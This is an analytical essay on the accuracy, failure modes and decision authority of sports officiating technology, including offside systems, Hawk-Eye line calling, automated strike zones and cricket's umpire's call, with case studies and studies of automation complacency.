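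Offside is harder to test because the system must find several players' positions at the moment a teammate plays the ball. FIFA therefore assesses four parts of a semi-automated system: offside lines, ball tracking, tracking of players' bodies and alerts.

The 2022 version of FIFA's *Offside Technology Test Manual* describes 30 simulated offside situations at known positions on the pitch. The provider draws offside lines on the camera images, and testers compare them with the positions measured by a total station, a very accurate surveying instrument.

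FIFA's *VOL testing process* (VOL stands for virtual offside line) requires a system to pass at two stadiums. Testers begin with flat markers across the whole pitch. They then hang a marker in the air, because an attacker's head or shoulder can be offside while the feet are not. The FIFA (2026) manual also includes a test with real players, followed by tests of the tracking and of the system's logic in a match. The FIFA (2025) manual includes three-dimensional motion-capture data to check body tracking.

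FIFA acknowledges that the measured position of a line can depend on which pixel a tester selects. Testers now judge whether the line falls within set tolerances, which reduces this human error. But a pass or fail gives less information than a distance, since a barely acceptable line gets the same result as a nearly perfect one.

The MIT Sports Lab analysed the test data for the semi-automated offside system used at the 2022 World Cup, and a group at Victoria University validated its limb tracking. FIFA's announcement named both but gave no error in centimetres. Refereeing World's *Advanced SAOT at World Cup 2026* (2026), which reproduces a FIFA text, says that the 2026 version was also independently validated. A joint venture between FIFA and Hawk-Eye developed the 2026 version's logic, so FIFA helped create the system that its own quality programme assessed. This makes outside testing more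 important and is a reason to publish the testers' measurements.

### How far a player moves between frames

Suppose an attacker runs towards the goal at 8 metres per second while a defender moves the other way at 2 metres per second. The gap between them changes by 10 metres per second, or 1 cm per millisecond. Any error in the timing of the pass therefore becomes an error in the offside measurement:

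$$\text{position error} = \text{relative speed} \times \text{timing error}$$

FIFA's cameras typically record positions 50 times a second, or once every 20 milliseconds. If the gap between an attacker and a defender is changing at 10 metres per second, it changes by 20 cm between frames. If the system assigns the kick to the nearest frame, the timing can be off by up to 10 milliseconds and the measured gap by up to 10 cm, with an average error of 5 cm.

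The ball used at the 2022 World Cup contained a sensor that sent data 500 times a second, or once every 2 milliseconds, so the nearest reading is at most 1 millisecond from the kick, which reduces the error to 1 cm. The 2026 system uses a ball sensor where one is available and otherwise relies on optical tracking.

The sensor times the kick more accurately but does not show where the players were at that moment, so the software has to estimate their positions between camera frames. If it draws a straight line between two frames, its largest error is *a*Δ*t*²/8, where *a* is the acceleration and Δ*t* is the time between frames. At 50 frames per second, this is 0.25 mm for a torso accelerating at 5 metres per second squared and 1.5 cm for a foot accelerating at 300 metres per second squared. Fitting a curved path to more frames could reduce the error.

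The answer also depends on which moment the rule treats as the kick, which a faster sensor cannot determine. If the foot and ball stay in contact for 10 milliseconds, measuring at the end of contact instead of the beginning changes the gap by another 10 cm.

These errors combine with errors in locating the players' bodies. If the timing, line placement and body tracking have independent typical errors of 1, 3 and 4 cm, the typical combined error is √(1² + 3² + 4²), or about 5 cm. Testing each part separately helps find faults, but someone still has to measure the error of the whole system.

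At the 2026 World Cup, the semi-automated offside system sent an audio alert to the on-field officials only in clear cases, when a player was more than 10 cm offside, according to TNT Sports' *Updated semi-automated offside technology will be introduced at World Cup* (2026). Players were also 3D-scanned before the tournament to improve accuracy, according to FIFA's *Faster offside decisions, more stable referee body cams and more analysis opportunities* (2026). The 29 tracked points on a player do not outline the whole body, and offside can depend on the part that sticks out farthest.

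### Accurate compared with which strike zone?

Unlike the lines on a tennis court, the edges of a baseball strike zone are invisible. The traditional rulebook defines the zone as a three-dimensional space above home plate, with a top and bottom that depend on the batter's stance. Major League Baseball (MLB) uses a different zone for its Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) system. MLB's *ABS Dashboard* defines it as a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide and extending from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's measured height.

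For a batter 72 inches tall, the bottom edge of the automated strike zone is 19.4 inches above the ground and the top edge is 38.5 inches. Crouching does not change either height. An error of one inch in the batter's measured height would move the top edge by about half an inch, even if the cameras tracked the pitch perfectly.

Judging pitches at the middle of the plate also changes some calls. Suppose a curveball is falling at an angle of 8 degrees and just touches the bottom of the zone at the front of the plate. It drops about another 1.2 inches over the 8.5 inches to the middle. The pitch would be a strike under a rule that counts any contact with a three-dimensional zone, but it is a ball under the automated zone. Better cameras would not resolve the disagreement, because each call is correct under its own definition.

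"Inside Baseball", a study by Wang and co-authors that Lee and colleagues summarise, traces seven years of MLB's experiments with an automated strike zone. The designers looked beyond the written rule to technical feasibility and cost, and they wanted continuity with the way umpires already called pitches. That last aim is close to Collins and Evans's view that machines should preserve the traditional criterion. Because the zone depends on such design choices, an umpire's accuracy score can change when the league redraws it, even if the umpire calls every pitch as before. To avoid this problem, Lee and colleagues compare twelve seasons of calls with one fixed reference zone and account separately for changes in the official definition.

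MLB's dashboard shows how many calls players challenged and how many the system overturned, but not how far off the system's pitch measurements might be. Lee and colleagues report that the system had overturned 4,525 of 8,447 challenged calls, or 53.6%, by 24 August 2026. If the cameras measured every pitch an inch too low, the dashboard would still present the resulting reversals as umpires' mistakes.

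### When the system supplies its own reference answer

Research on officials can have the same weakness. Almog and colleagues treat Hawk-Eye's readings as the truth, so a small bias in the system could affect their conclusions about the closest balls.

By one estimate, officials without review called "in" on only about 43% of balls within 20 mm of a line. If those balls were evenly spread, unbiased officials should have called "in" on 50%. A bias in Hawk-Eye could produce this gap. If the officials were perfectly accurate and Hawk-Eye placed every ball 2.8 mm too far in, the officials would appear to call "in" on 43% of the balls, because 2.8 mm is 7% of the 40 mm zone. Real officials cannot see that precisely, so a larger bias would be needed to produce the same result, perhaps 4 or 5 mm.

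An average error of that size on a line would still be within the ITF's 5 mm limit. There is no evidence that Hawk-Eye had such a bias, and research on how people see moving objects offers another explanation for why the officials' calls leaned one way. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need independent high-speed film of some of the same bounces as well as Hawk-Eye's readings.

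Comparisons over time are less affected by a system's bias. If Hawk-Eye places balls 3 mm too far inward both before and after a rule change, the error largely cancels out when researchers compare the two periods. This works only if the bias stays constant, so researchers need to know when the cameras or software changed. The ITF requires makers to report changes that might affect performance, usually at least two weeks before using them in a tournament.

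## How officiating systems fail

Ordinary measurement error in a good line-calling system is a few millimetres, so it changes only close calls. A system can also fail because someone switches it off, its cameras lose sight of the ball, or an operator feeds it the wrong recording. These failures can cause errors large enough for everyone watching to see. The wrong result can still stand, because officials may see or hear exactly what they would from a working system.

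### A system that was off

On 6 July 2025, in Wimbledon's first year without line judges, Sonay Kartal of Britain played Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova of Russia in the fourth round on Centre Court. Pavlyuchenkova was serving at 4–4 in the first set and needed one point for the game when Kartal hit a backhand long. The electronic line-calling system did not call it out. Pavlyuchenkova stopped, and the chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted play. He told the crowd he was checking whether the system was running, because there had been no audio call. BBC's *'Human error'* reports that after a telephone call he announced that the system had been unable to track the point and ordered a replay. TSN's *Wimbledon call wrong due to electronic system malfunction* reports that Pavlyuchenkova missed a forehand on the replayed point and lost the game a few points later. She still won the match in two sets.

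The All England Club, which runs the tournament, first said that an operator's error had turned the system off for that one point. Later that day it corrected itself, saying that tracking had been off on part of the server's side of the court for a whole game and that the system had missed three calls. Helwerth had made the first two himself without knowing that anything was wrong.

According to AP's *Why is Wimbledon blaming human error for a mistake* (2025), staff normally shut the system down between matches, and someone did so by accident during this one. The club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, would not say who, but she said the review official and the Hawk-Eye official should have told Helwerth that it was off. AP says the outage lasted three points, though that may count only the points with a missing call.

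So at least three people besides the operator could have noticed. Helwerth had the best clue, since he had twice called a ball that the machine should have called. But both calls were correct, so nothing forced him to ask why the automated voice had stayed silent. Pavlyuchenkova said Helwerth told her after the match that he had seen that the third ball was out, while Bolton assumed he had not seen it properly. If Pavlyuchenkova is right, Helwerth saw that the ball was out and didn't call it, although the rules allowed him to.

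The club then removed the operators' ability to turn off ball tracking by hand, and told Sky Sports that the error could not happen again (*Wimbledon officials apologise to players after line-calling technology turned off in malfunction*, 2025). That is probably true of this error, but tracking could still stop for other reasons, such as a frozen program or a loose cable. For 2026 the club also put "out" and "fault" on the scoreboards after feedback about the new system, according to AP's *Wimbledon introduces video review on six courts for this year's tournament* (2026). The signs help people who miss the voice, but a blank scoreboard is as ambiguous as silence, since it appears both when a ball is in and when nothing is tracking it. The umpire would need a separate signal that tracking is live on both sides of the net.

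The club said throughout that it had full confidence in the accuracy of the ball tracking and that the error was human. Nobody has shown otherwise, but the distinction is little use to players, who rely on the whole operation. The club's own spokesman said the operation needs the operators, the review official and the technology to work together. On Centre Court it missed three calls in one game, while the ITF's Gold limit is one such failure per 12 hours.

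### Cameras that could not see the ball

The goal-line system failed at Villa Park on 17 June 2020, although the officials had tested it before kick-off and found it working. In the 42nd minute, Aston Villa's goalkeeper, Orjan Nyland, caught a free kick from Sheffield United's Oliver Norwood, collided with a teammate and carried the ball over his own line. The referee, Michael Oliver, received no signal on his watch or in his earpiece, and did not award a goal.

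Hawk-Eye, which ran the system, said that the goalkeeper, another Villa player and the post had hidden the ball from all seven cameras around the goal. Its statement in the Premier League's *MW30 VAR review* (2020) said that the company had never seen such a blockage in more than 9,000 matches, and that the system had "remained functional throughout". That was true in the narrow sense that no part had broken. But because the ball was hidden from the cameras, the system sent the officials no signal, just as it does when the ball stays out of the goal.

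Unlike Helwerth, these officials had a second observer with replays, the video assistant referee (VAR). The VAR could have checked the goal, and 69 seconds passed before the next break in play, according to NBC Sports' *Statement on Aston Villa v Sheffield United VAR, Goal Decision System error*. The body in charge of English professional referees later said the VAR had chosen not to intervene, because the on-field officials had received no signal and the situation was unique.

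This reasoning treats the missing signal as evidence that there was no goal. Normally it is excellent evidence, though if the cameras cannot detect the ball, the watch gives no signal whether or not the ball is in, and the officials have only the replay to go on. But nobody told the VAR that the cameras could not detect the ball. Guernsey Press' *Why were Blades' celebrations cut short by technology?* (2020) expected little to change, with VARs continuing to trust the technology unless it had obviously failed.

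Hawk-Eye could in principle send a "ball not visible" alert, but officials would soon ignore it if it went off every time a goalkeeper smothered the ball. Parasuraman and Riley described this false-alarm problem. An alert sent only to the VAR, and only when the ball disappeared close to the line, would be easier to tolerate.

The match ended 0–0. Sky Sports calculated that without the point, Villa would have been relegated on goal difference and Bournemouth would have stayed up by a single goal. That assumes everything else would have happened as it did, which nobody can know, because more than half the match was left to play.

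### The wrong microphone

Cricket umpires use sound to help decide whether the ball has touched the bat. A system called Snicko shows the noise from microphones in the stumps as a trace beside the video, frame by frame. If the trace spikes as the ball passes the bat, the batter probably hit it.

On 17 December 2025, in the third Ashes Test in Adelaide, Australia's Alex Carey had scored 72 when England appealed for a catch behind the wicket. The umpire, Ahsan Raza, said not out, and England asked for a review. Snicko showed a large spike, but it came before the ball reached the bat, so the television umpire, Chris Gaffaney, let the decision stand. Carey told reporters that evening that he thought he had touched the ball. He was eventually out for 106, so the mistake allowed him another 34 runs.

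BBG Sports, which owns Snicko, took responsibility the same day, saying its operator must have selected the microphone at the bowler's end. The statement in Sky Sports' *Snicko operator admits mistake led to incorrect Alex Carey not out decision* presents this as the only possible conclusion, given that Carey had admitted hitting the ball. The company therefore inferred the fault from Carey's admission and did not cite a record of what the operator had done. The explanation is also incomplete, because sound takes about 0.06 seconds to travel the length of a pitch, which by itself would make the spike late. If the wrong microphone was the cause, some other difference in how the system handled its signal must have made the spike early.

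Gaffaney could see that something was odd. The former umpire Simon Taufel said that he had never seen such a spike without the bat or ball hitting something, and that there was nothing else to hit. His instinct was that Carey had hit the ball, according to *England, umpire expert suggest faulty technology saved Carey*. But Taufel explained that to reverse a not-out decision, the television umpire needs a clear deflection, or a spike when the ball is level with the bat or up to one frame later. Under that rule, a misaligned spike counts as too little evidence. Michael Atherton, a former England captain, thought that the result was wrong but that Gaffaney could not have made any other decision.

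The rule is sensible if the only doubt is whether the bat made the noise. It does not cover doubt about whether the equipment has matched the right sound to the right picture, although the mismatch between them was a sign of trouble. A better procedure would let the umpire ask the operator to check the microphone before ruling. In RNZ's *'Snicko' technology under fire again in Ashes test* (2025), Cricket Australia's chief executive, Todd Greenberg, described two human errors: the umpire's original decision and a fail-safe that did not work.

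The match referee gave England their review back the next morning, but could not give them Carey's wicket. Both teams disputed Snicko's evidence on the second day. Australia were angry when England's Jamie Smith survived one review, and Smith was unhappy when he lost another because of a spike one frame after the ball had passed his bat, although that gap was within the permitted margin. *'Snicko needs to be sacked'* (Roller, 2025) reports that Ricky Ponting, a former Australia captain, claimed umpires could not trust the system. Neither ruling was clearly wrong, but after one acknowledged failure, players could not tell an accurate reading from a faulty one.

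Roller adds that the host broadcaster chooses and pays for the edge-detection system, and that Snicko is understood to be the cheaper of the two that the International Cricket Council (ICC) licensed at the time. In October 2026 a third system, Sonic, won approval for India's tour of New Zealand after what its backers called extensive testing and independent assessment. The approval covers that tour only, according to Rediff's *India-New Zealand series to debut DRS's new 'Sonic' technology* (2026). Testers would also need to watch operators set up and run a system under match conditions, because testing only how well it detects a faint edge would not have prevented the Adelaide mistake.

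### A touch that only the ball registered

Matching a sensor trace to a picture also decided Croatia's World Cup match against Portugal on 2 July 2026, but there people disputed whether a touch so slight should count. Few had grounds to say that the sensor was wrong.

Portugal went 2–1 up against Croatia in the fourth minute of added time. Nine minutes later Croatia's Ivan Perisic sent the ball into the penalty area. It came off the Portugal defender Renato Veiga to Mario Pasalic, who set up Josko Gvardiol to score. The officials on the field gave the goal, according to the Press Association's *Fifa says 'heartbeat graphic' from data inside ball got Croatia VAR call*. After replays, the question was whether another Croatian, Igor Matanovic, had touched the ball before it hit Veiga. If he had, offside would be judged from the moment of his touch, when Pasalic was in an offside position. The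 referee went to the sideline during the review, according to Michigan Public's *Croatia vs. Portugal* (2026). He disallowed the goal, and Croatia were eliminated.

In a statement reproduced in Croatia Week's *FIFA explains why Croatia's late equaliser against Portugal was disallowed*, FIFA said that data from the sensor in the ball had proved the contact. The decision can be defended because the offside law applies when a teammate has played or touched the ball, and it sets no minimum force. An official who ignored a faint touch would be inventing a threshold, and would have to apply it to the next team as well.

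Croatia's supporters can accept the sensor reading and still object. Offside is meant to stop attackers from gaining an advantage by waiting behind the defence, and a touch too slight to notice hardly changes what the defenders can do. Before balls had sensors, officials who could not see such a touch would have let the goal stand. A more sensitive instrument has made the law stricter without anyone voting to change it. Collins and Evans made much the same argument about skidding tennis balls.

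FIFA has the stronger argument about the ruling, because referees have to apply the law as written. The objection is to the law itself. Lawmakers could answer it by requiring a touch that visibly changes the ball's path, but referees would then have to judge what counts as visible and could no longer settle the matter with the sensor.

The word "proved" also slightly overstates what the sensor alone can show. The sensor records only a jolt and its time. Officials have to use the video to work out who caused it, which is reliable only if the sensor and video clocks agree. In the quarter-final against England, FIFA used the same sensor to reject Norway's claim that the ball had hit an overhead camera cable before a goal. According to PBS's *What to know about new rules and technology*, FIFA said that the trace "showed no peak". A missing peak is good evidence that there was no touch only if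 the sensor rarely misses light touches, and a small peak is good evidence of a touch only if the sensor rarely produces one without contact. Making the sensor more sensitive reduces missed touches but tends to increase false peaks. Outsiders would need both error rates to judge the two rulings.

### Failures that look like rulings

Two days after Pavlyuchenkova's match, the line-calling system at Wimbledon failed again, with much less harm. The recorded voice called "fault" during a rally between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov. A fault can occur only on a serve, so everyone knew at once that the call was wrong. The umpire stopped play, made a telephone call and had the point replayed. The club said the system had not recognised the start of the point because Fritz had begun his service motion while a ball boy or girl was still crossing the net, according to BBC's *Point replayed in Fritz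 match after line call 'malfunction'* (2025).

| Failure | What the officials received | What it normally means |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking off, Wimbledon | Silence | The ball was in |
| Ball hidden, Villa Park | No signal on the watch | No goal |
| Wrong microphone, Adelaide | A spike out of step with the picture | Something other than the bat made the noise |
| Start of point missed, Wimbledon | "Fault" in mid-rally | Nothing, because it cannot happen |

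Only the last failure was immediately apparent. The first two were the hardest to detect because live line calling and goal-line technology give no output for their most common ruling. This avoids interrupting play with a call of "in" after every shot, but it also means that a system that has stopped working still gives the correct output for most balls. If Kartal had kept her shots inside the lines throughout that game, the outage would have affected no calls.

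People can still catch a silent failure by considering how far the system's output is from what they saw. Suppose that in a million bounces a system fails to call ten balls that land 30 cm out, and an umpire mistakes one good ball for a ball that far out. If she sees an uncalled ball land 30 cm out, the odds are ten to one that the system has failed. But in the same million bounces she might mistake a thousand good balls for balls 5 mm out, so when a ball looks that close she should accept the lack of a call. These numbers are invented, but in general human misjudgments become much rarer as the distance grows, while an outage is equally likely at any distance. An umpire who rightly defers to the system on every close call should therefore be quick to doubt it when it doesn't call a ball she saw land well out.

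### Why people stop checking

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are poor at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth, working for the Royal Air Force, asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double step. Within half an hour they were missing more of these.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers at a simulated flight console keep a target centred and manage fuel while a program monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers had to catch any faults the program missed. For one group, the program's reliability stayed constant, while for the other it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the group with constant reliability was catching far fewer of the missed faults than the other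 group. But when the gauges were the volunteers' only task, they caught missed faults very well whether the reliability was constant or not.

This second result fits the chair umpire's situation. Helwerth was also keeping score and managing the players and the crowd, so checking that a voice had spoken after each ball was one small task among many.

The same effect appeared in later experiments under other conditions. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the gauges to the centre of the display, where people could hardly avoid looking at them, and the problem persisted. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once, which is closer to sport, and people were more likely to miss the failure late in a session than early. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the effect occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not prevent it.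 None of these experiments tested sports officials. In the 1993 study, even the more reliable version of the program missed one fault in eight, so its users were reminded to stay alert far more often than any referee is by goal-line technology.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to calling this complacency. They argued that someone with other work to do should check a very reliable machine only occasionally, and will therefore miss some failures through bad luck. To show that people check too little, researchers have to compare how often people check with how often they should. This argument seems right. Telling umpires to monitor a system that almost never fails more closely would distract them from duties that matter in every match. It makes more sense to alert them with a hard-to-miss signal when tracking stops.

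Line judges used to provide a second opinion without anyone having to plan for it. They called every ball whether or not the cameras were working, so an outage could deprive a player of a review but could not leave a ball uncalled. Feng Li (2025), a professor at Bayes Business School in London, notes that Wimbledon replaced all 300 of them and kept about 80 as court assistants with no say in the calls. He doubts that mixing people and machines is the answer, because it blurs responsibilities. The Pavlyuchenkova match supports his view to some extent, since an umpire, a review official and a Hawk-Eye official all failed to act. But an umpire can usually see that a ball is 30 cm out without the help of line judges, provided everyone understands that the call is the umpire's job when the system fails.

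### How often it happens

No governing body in tennis, football or cricket appears to publish the number of system failures per match or season. The closest available figure is Hawk-Eye's remark about one failure in 9,000 matches. Taken at face value, that is consistent with a true rate between about one in 1,600 and one in 360,000. At the observed rate, a referee who took charge of 30 matches a year would expect one failure every 300 years. In the 2025–26 Ashes, the former England bowler Steven Finn counted "three or four incidents" with Snicko by the third Test, but this is a commentator's tally, and some of the rulings he counted may have been right.

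Counts of this kind are also likely to be too low, because a silent failure is counted only if somebody notices it. The All England Club's first statement mentioned one missed call, and an investigation later found two more. Airport security software addresses this problem by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage and recording how many the screeners spot. A tennis tournament could similarly switch off tracking on one side of a practice court, without telling the umpire, and record how many balls land out before anyone asks whether the system is on.

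## Who has the last word

An umpire who suspects that a machine is wrong can act on the suspicion only if the rules allow it. At Wimbledon in 2025 Helwerth could have called the ball himself, while in Dubai in 2007 Herfel had to announce a ruling he did not believe. Sports that use similar cameras give their officials very different powers:

| System | Who calls first | Who may ask for a check | What reverses the first call | Whose ruling binds |
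|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis challenge | Line judge or chair umpire | A player | Any disagreement with the machine | The machine |
| Tennis, full electronic calling | The machine | Nobody | Nothing | The machine |
| MLB challenge | Home-plate umpire | Batter, pitcher or catcher | Any disagreement with the machine | The machine |
| Korean baseball | The machine | Nobody | Nothing | The machine |
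| Football video review | Referee | Video assistant or referee | A clear and obvious error | The referee |
| NBA goaltending review | Referee on court | Referees, or a team by challenge | Clear and conclusive evidence | Replay-centre official, using the software's reading |
| Cricket, leg before wicket | Umpire on the field | Batter or fielding captain | A projected path outside a set margin | The machine, except within that margin |

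### When any disagreement is enough

In tennis challenges and in Major League Baseball, a review overturns the official's call whenever the machine's result differs, however small the margin. The rules limit how often players can challenge a call. At most professional tennis events with challenges, a player may make three unsuccessful ones per set and one more in a tie-break. A baseball team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed.

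Baseball's rules also try to make players decide alone. A player challenges a call by tapping his cap or helmet within roughly two seconds of the pitch, according to *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System*, and MLB forbids coaches and teammates to help. A team with no challenges left gets one for each extra inning but can't save it for the next, according to ESPN's *MLB unveils ABS challenge system guidelines for 2026 season*. Nobody may challenge while a fielder is standing in as pitcher, which mostly happens when the result is no longer in doubt.

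The umpire still has the last word on nearly every pitch. Lee and colleagues counted 4.28 challenges per game, and umpires call roughly 150 pitches per game, so about 97% of their calls go unchallenged. But players made at least one challenge in 98.7% of games, so an umpire can expect to have a call publicly checked in almost every game, without knowing in advance which call it will be.

If the electronic system cannot rule on a tennis challenge, the original call stands. Under full electronic calling there is no original call, so the chair umpire has to make one. If the umpire did not see the ball well enough to decide, the players replay the point.

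### Errors that have to be clear

IFAB, which writes football's laws, lets the video assistant intervene only for a "clear and obvious error" or a serious missed incident in certain situations, such as goals, penalties and straight red cards. The referee makes the final decision, often after watching a replay beside the pitch. If the video equipment fails, the referee's decisions stand.

Suppose a video assistant thinks a penalty decision is 60% likely to be wrong. The assistant would recommend a change if football went by the likelier answer, as tennis does. Under football's standard, the decision stands, and if the 60% is accurate, decisions like it will be wrong six times in ten. IFAB accepts some wrong decisions in exchange for fewer interruptions.

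The same standard does not apply to measured offsides. Officials can disallow a goal because an attacker's foot was 2 cm beyond the last defender, even though nobody in the stadium could have called the original decision an obvious error. Football therefore defers to the referee on judgments such as whether a tackle was a foul, and to the measurement on position. Deferring to the measurement is reasonable only as far as it is accurate.

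In the NBA, an official and a program share the work of ruling on goaltending, which is illegal interference with a shot, such as touching the ball on its way down to the basket. The league introduced the software at its replay centre in New Jersey at the start of the 2025–26 season, according to the sports website Defector. An official finds the video frame in which a player touched the ball. The program then uses tracking data to work out whether the ball was rising or falling, whether it had already hit the backboard, and whether it was inside the imaginary cylinder above the basket.

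The program determines whether the ball is rising or falling in whichever frame the official picks. If the video runs at 60 frames per second and the official picks a frame that is one too late, a ball touched on its way up could register as falling, but only if the player touched it within about 17 milliseconds of the top of its flight. The official's choice of frame may therefore decide the ruling on the closest shots, though it will not matter for nearly all others.

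The league used the tool for just over 80 reviews in its first season, which had 1,230 regular-season games plus the playoffs. If replay officials can't find clear or conclusive evidence, the original call stands. The NBA's commissioner, Adam Silver, wants machines to make all the "so-called objective calls" instantly. Speed is the main obstacle. Replay officials now take an average of 40 seconds to decide whether a ball went out of bounds, and the league is aiming for an alert within about half a second.

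The referees who spoke to Defector all supported using better technology to correct their errors, but they were less enthusiastic about machines making the initial calls. One of them, Zach Zarba, worried about the effect on the flow of the game. That concern would apply even to a more accurate machine, because an automated alert has to stop play before anyone can benefit from it.

### Cricket's umpire's call

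A batter can be out leg before wicket (LBW) if the ball hits the body, usually a leg, and would otherwise have hit the wicket. Software has to project the path the ball would have taken, so even a perfect record of its flight up to the impact leaves some doubt.

Cricket deals with this doubt by giving the umpire's original decision some weight. Under the ICC playing conditions for the 2026 men's T20 World Cup, the ball-tracking system reports one of three results for the wicket. "Hitting" means the centre of the ball would have passed inside the outline of the stumps and bails. "Umpire's call" means the ball would have touched the wicket, but its centre would have been outside that outline. "Missing" means the ball would not have touched the wicket.

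The wicket is 22.86 cm wide, so its outer edge is 11.43 cm from the middle. A new ball is 22.4 to 22.9 cm around, which gives it a radius of about 3.6 cm. If the ball is low enough to hit the stumps and meets every other condition for LBW, the outcomes are:

| Projected distance of the ball's centre from the middle of the wicket | System's report | If the umpire said out | If the umpire said not out |
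|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 11.4 cm | Hitting | Out | Out |
| 11.4 to 15.0 cm | Umpire's call | Out | Not out |
| More than 15.0 cm | Missing | Not out | Not out |

If a ball's centre would have passed 12.4 cm from the middle of the wicket, the centre is 1 cm outside the wicket, but 2.6 cm of the ball overlaps it. This is umpire's call, so the decision would stand whether the umpire had given the batter out or not out. A ball can hit the wicket with its centre anywhere in a strip about 30 cm wide, and umpire's call covers about 7 cm of that strip, or 24%.

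The margin for umpire's call covers only cases where the system's best estimate is that the ball would have hit. If the system projects a miss of even 1 mm, the batter is not out, whatever the umpire decided.

Suppose, for illustration, that the projection's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 cm, and that every nearby path is equally likely beforehand. A projected miss of 1 mm then leaves a 47% chance that the ball would have hit, yet it is enough to reverse an "out". Reversing a "not out" takes a projected overlap with the wicket of about 3.6 cm, which makes a hit more than 99% likely. The ball in the example has about a 96% chance of hitting. An umpire's "not out" would outweigh that projection only if umpires were at least 23 times as likely to say "not out" when a ball there would miss as when it would hit, and few umpires can see that well.

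So if projections are anywhere near that accurate, the half-ball margin results in fewer correct decisions. The rule makes more sense as protection for the umpire's first decision than as a safeguard against wrongly dismissing batters, because a batter whom the umpire has given out stays out even if the ball is projected to touch the wicket by only 1 mm. But an out decision is still overturned if the ball is projected to miss, however narrowly.

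The margin is also half a ball whether the software projects the path over one metre or two. The rules allow for the extra uncertainty of a longer projection only at greater distances. If the ball struck the batter 3 metres or more from the stumps, a "not out" decision stands even when the system shows "hitting". The same applies between 2.5 and 3 metres if the ball had travelled less than 40 cm after bouncing, which leaves the cameras little of the new path to measure.

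Each team is allowed two unsuccessful reviews per innings, and a review that ends in umpire's call does not count as one. That is fair to a batter or captain who was right about the ball's path and lost only because of the margin. For other evidence, such as replays, the television umpire needs "a high degree of confidence" to recommend a change and may not give the answer as a probability.

If technology fails, the umpire on the field decides from memory and whatever other evidence the television umpire can offer. The match referee can restore a review lost because of such a failure, unless other equipment could still have produced the right decision. England had a review restored this way in Adelaide.

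The ICC chooses these margins and can revise them. In 2025 it redrew the wicket zone to follow the actual outline of the stumps and bails. It has since revised its playing conditions for series starting on or after 1 October 2026, with the main changes covering time-wasting, ball sizes and fielding (Tripathi, 2026, *Key changes across formats with new ICC Playing Conditions*).

### What Korea removed, and what it redrew

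In Korean baseball, umpires announce the call a machine sends to their earpiece, and nobody can challenge it. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, used 1,203,755 pitches from 2021 to 2026 to study what the machine changed. Batters did not swing at 657,201 of them, so an umpire or the machine had to make the call.

The switch did two things at once. It ended the umpire's discretion, meaning any response to circumstances other than where the pitch went. It also replaced the zone that umpires had really been calling with a rectangle of a different shape. Cho and Lee separate the two with an identity:

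$$S^M - S^H = \underbrace{(S^M - \bar{S}^H)}_{\text{new geometry}} - \underbrace{(S^H - \bar{S}^H)}_{\text{lost discretion}}$$

*S*<sup>M</sup> is the machine's call, 1 for a strike and 0 for a ball. *S*<sup>H</sup> is the chance that a human would have called a strike in the same circumstances, and *S̄*<sup>H</sup> is the human average for that location across all circumstances. Suppose umpires called pitches at a certain location strikes 40% of the time on average, but only 33% of the time when the batter had two strikes and a third would end his turn. If the machine calls such a two-strike pitch a ball, the chance of a strike falls by 33 percentage points. The new zone lowers it by 40 points, and the end of the umpires' two-strike leniency raises it by 7.

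Umpires did show that leniency. On pitches within 5.5 cm of the edge of the automated zone, they were 6.7 percentage points less likely to call a strike when the batter had two strikes, and 6.1 points more likely when the batter was well ahead in the count. Both adjustments essentially disappeared under the automated system.

Catchers lost an advantage too. Some were good at "framing", or catching a pitch so that it looks like a strike. Before 2024, a catcher's framing in half of a season's games correlated with his framing in the other half at between 0.60 and 0.81. Afterwards, no correlation was distinguishable from zero. At Cho and Lee's value of 0.135 runs per strike, a catcher one standard deviation better than average had been worth about 4.5 runs a season through framing.

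Close pitches to star batters had been called strikes about 1.5 percentage points less often, a difference worth 0.9 runs a season. This result is weaker than the others because it shrinks and loses significance when the researchers compare locations less finely or use a different statistical model.

The automated zone's new shape changed more calls. Umpires had put the top of the zone at about 102 cm for the shortest batters and 105 cm for the tallest. The automated zone scales with height and reaches 110 cm for the tallest group. Pitches in its upper third became 13.9 percentage points more likely to be called strikes. When a left-handed pitcher faced a left-handed batter, the strike rate just beyond the inside edge rose from 21.5% to 42.2%.

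Few pitches land in the places where the calls changed, so the effect on results was small. Even for left-handed batters facing left-handed pitchers, the new zone added about one strike in every 23 turns at bat. An extra 10 cm of height had no detectable effect on how often a batter reached two strikes, and Cho and Lee can rule out an effect much above two percentage points.

Cho and Lee also report that human calls agreed with the automated rule on about 91.5% of pitches in 2022 and 2023, compared with 98.6% for the machine's own calls. The gap does not measure how much more accurately the machine locates pitches, because the umpires were calling a different zone. The machine's figure is below 100% mainly because Cho and Lee had to reconstruct the rule. It rises to 99.1% when they use the heights the system applied instead of the registered ones.

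Every Korean game switched at the same time, so the study has no comparison group of games that kept human umpires. Calls below the zone and beyond its outside edge were already changing between 2022 and 2023, so the machine did not cause all of the change there. The researchers also could not independently check the tracking data from before 2024. But the effects of the count and of framing vanished so abruptly that these problems are unlikely to explain their disappearance.

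In Korean baseball, the league now has the last word on balls and strikes instead of the umpire, because it sets the strike zone that the automated system applies to every pitch. In 2025 it lowered both the top and the bottom of the zone by 0.6% of the batter's height, or about 1.1 cm for someone 183 cm tall. The top of the zone for that batter is now 102 cm above the ground, compared with 98 cm in MLB.

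### Collins on when the umpire should yield

Harry Collins offers a principle for deciding such cases in *The Philosophy of Umpiring and the Introduction of Decision-Aid Technology* (2010). Umpires have what he calls ontological authority, meaning that within the game, a ball is out because the umpire called it out. People accepted this authority because umpires had a better view and more expertise than anyone else, which he calls "epistemological privilege". Television replays took away much of that privilege by showing millions of viewers mistakes that the umpire could not see.

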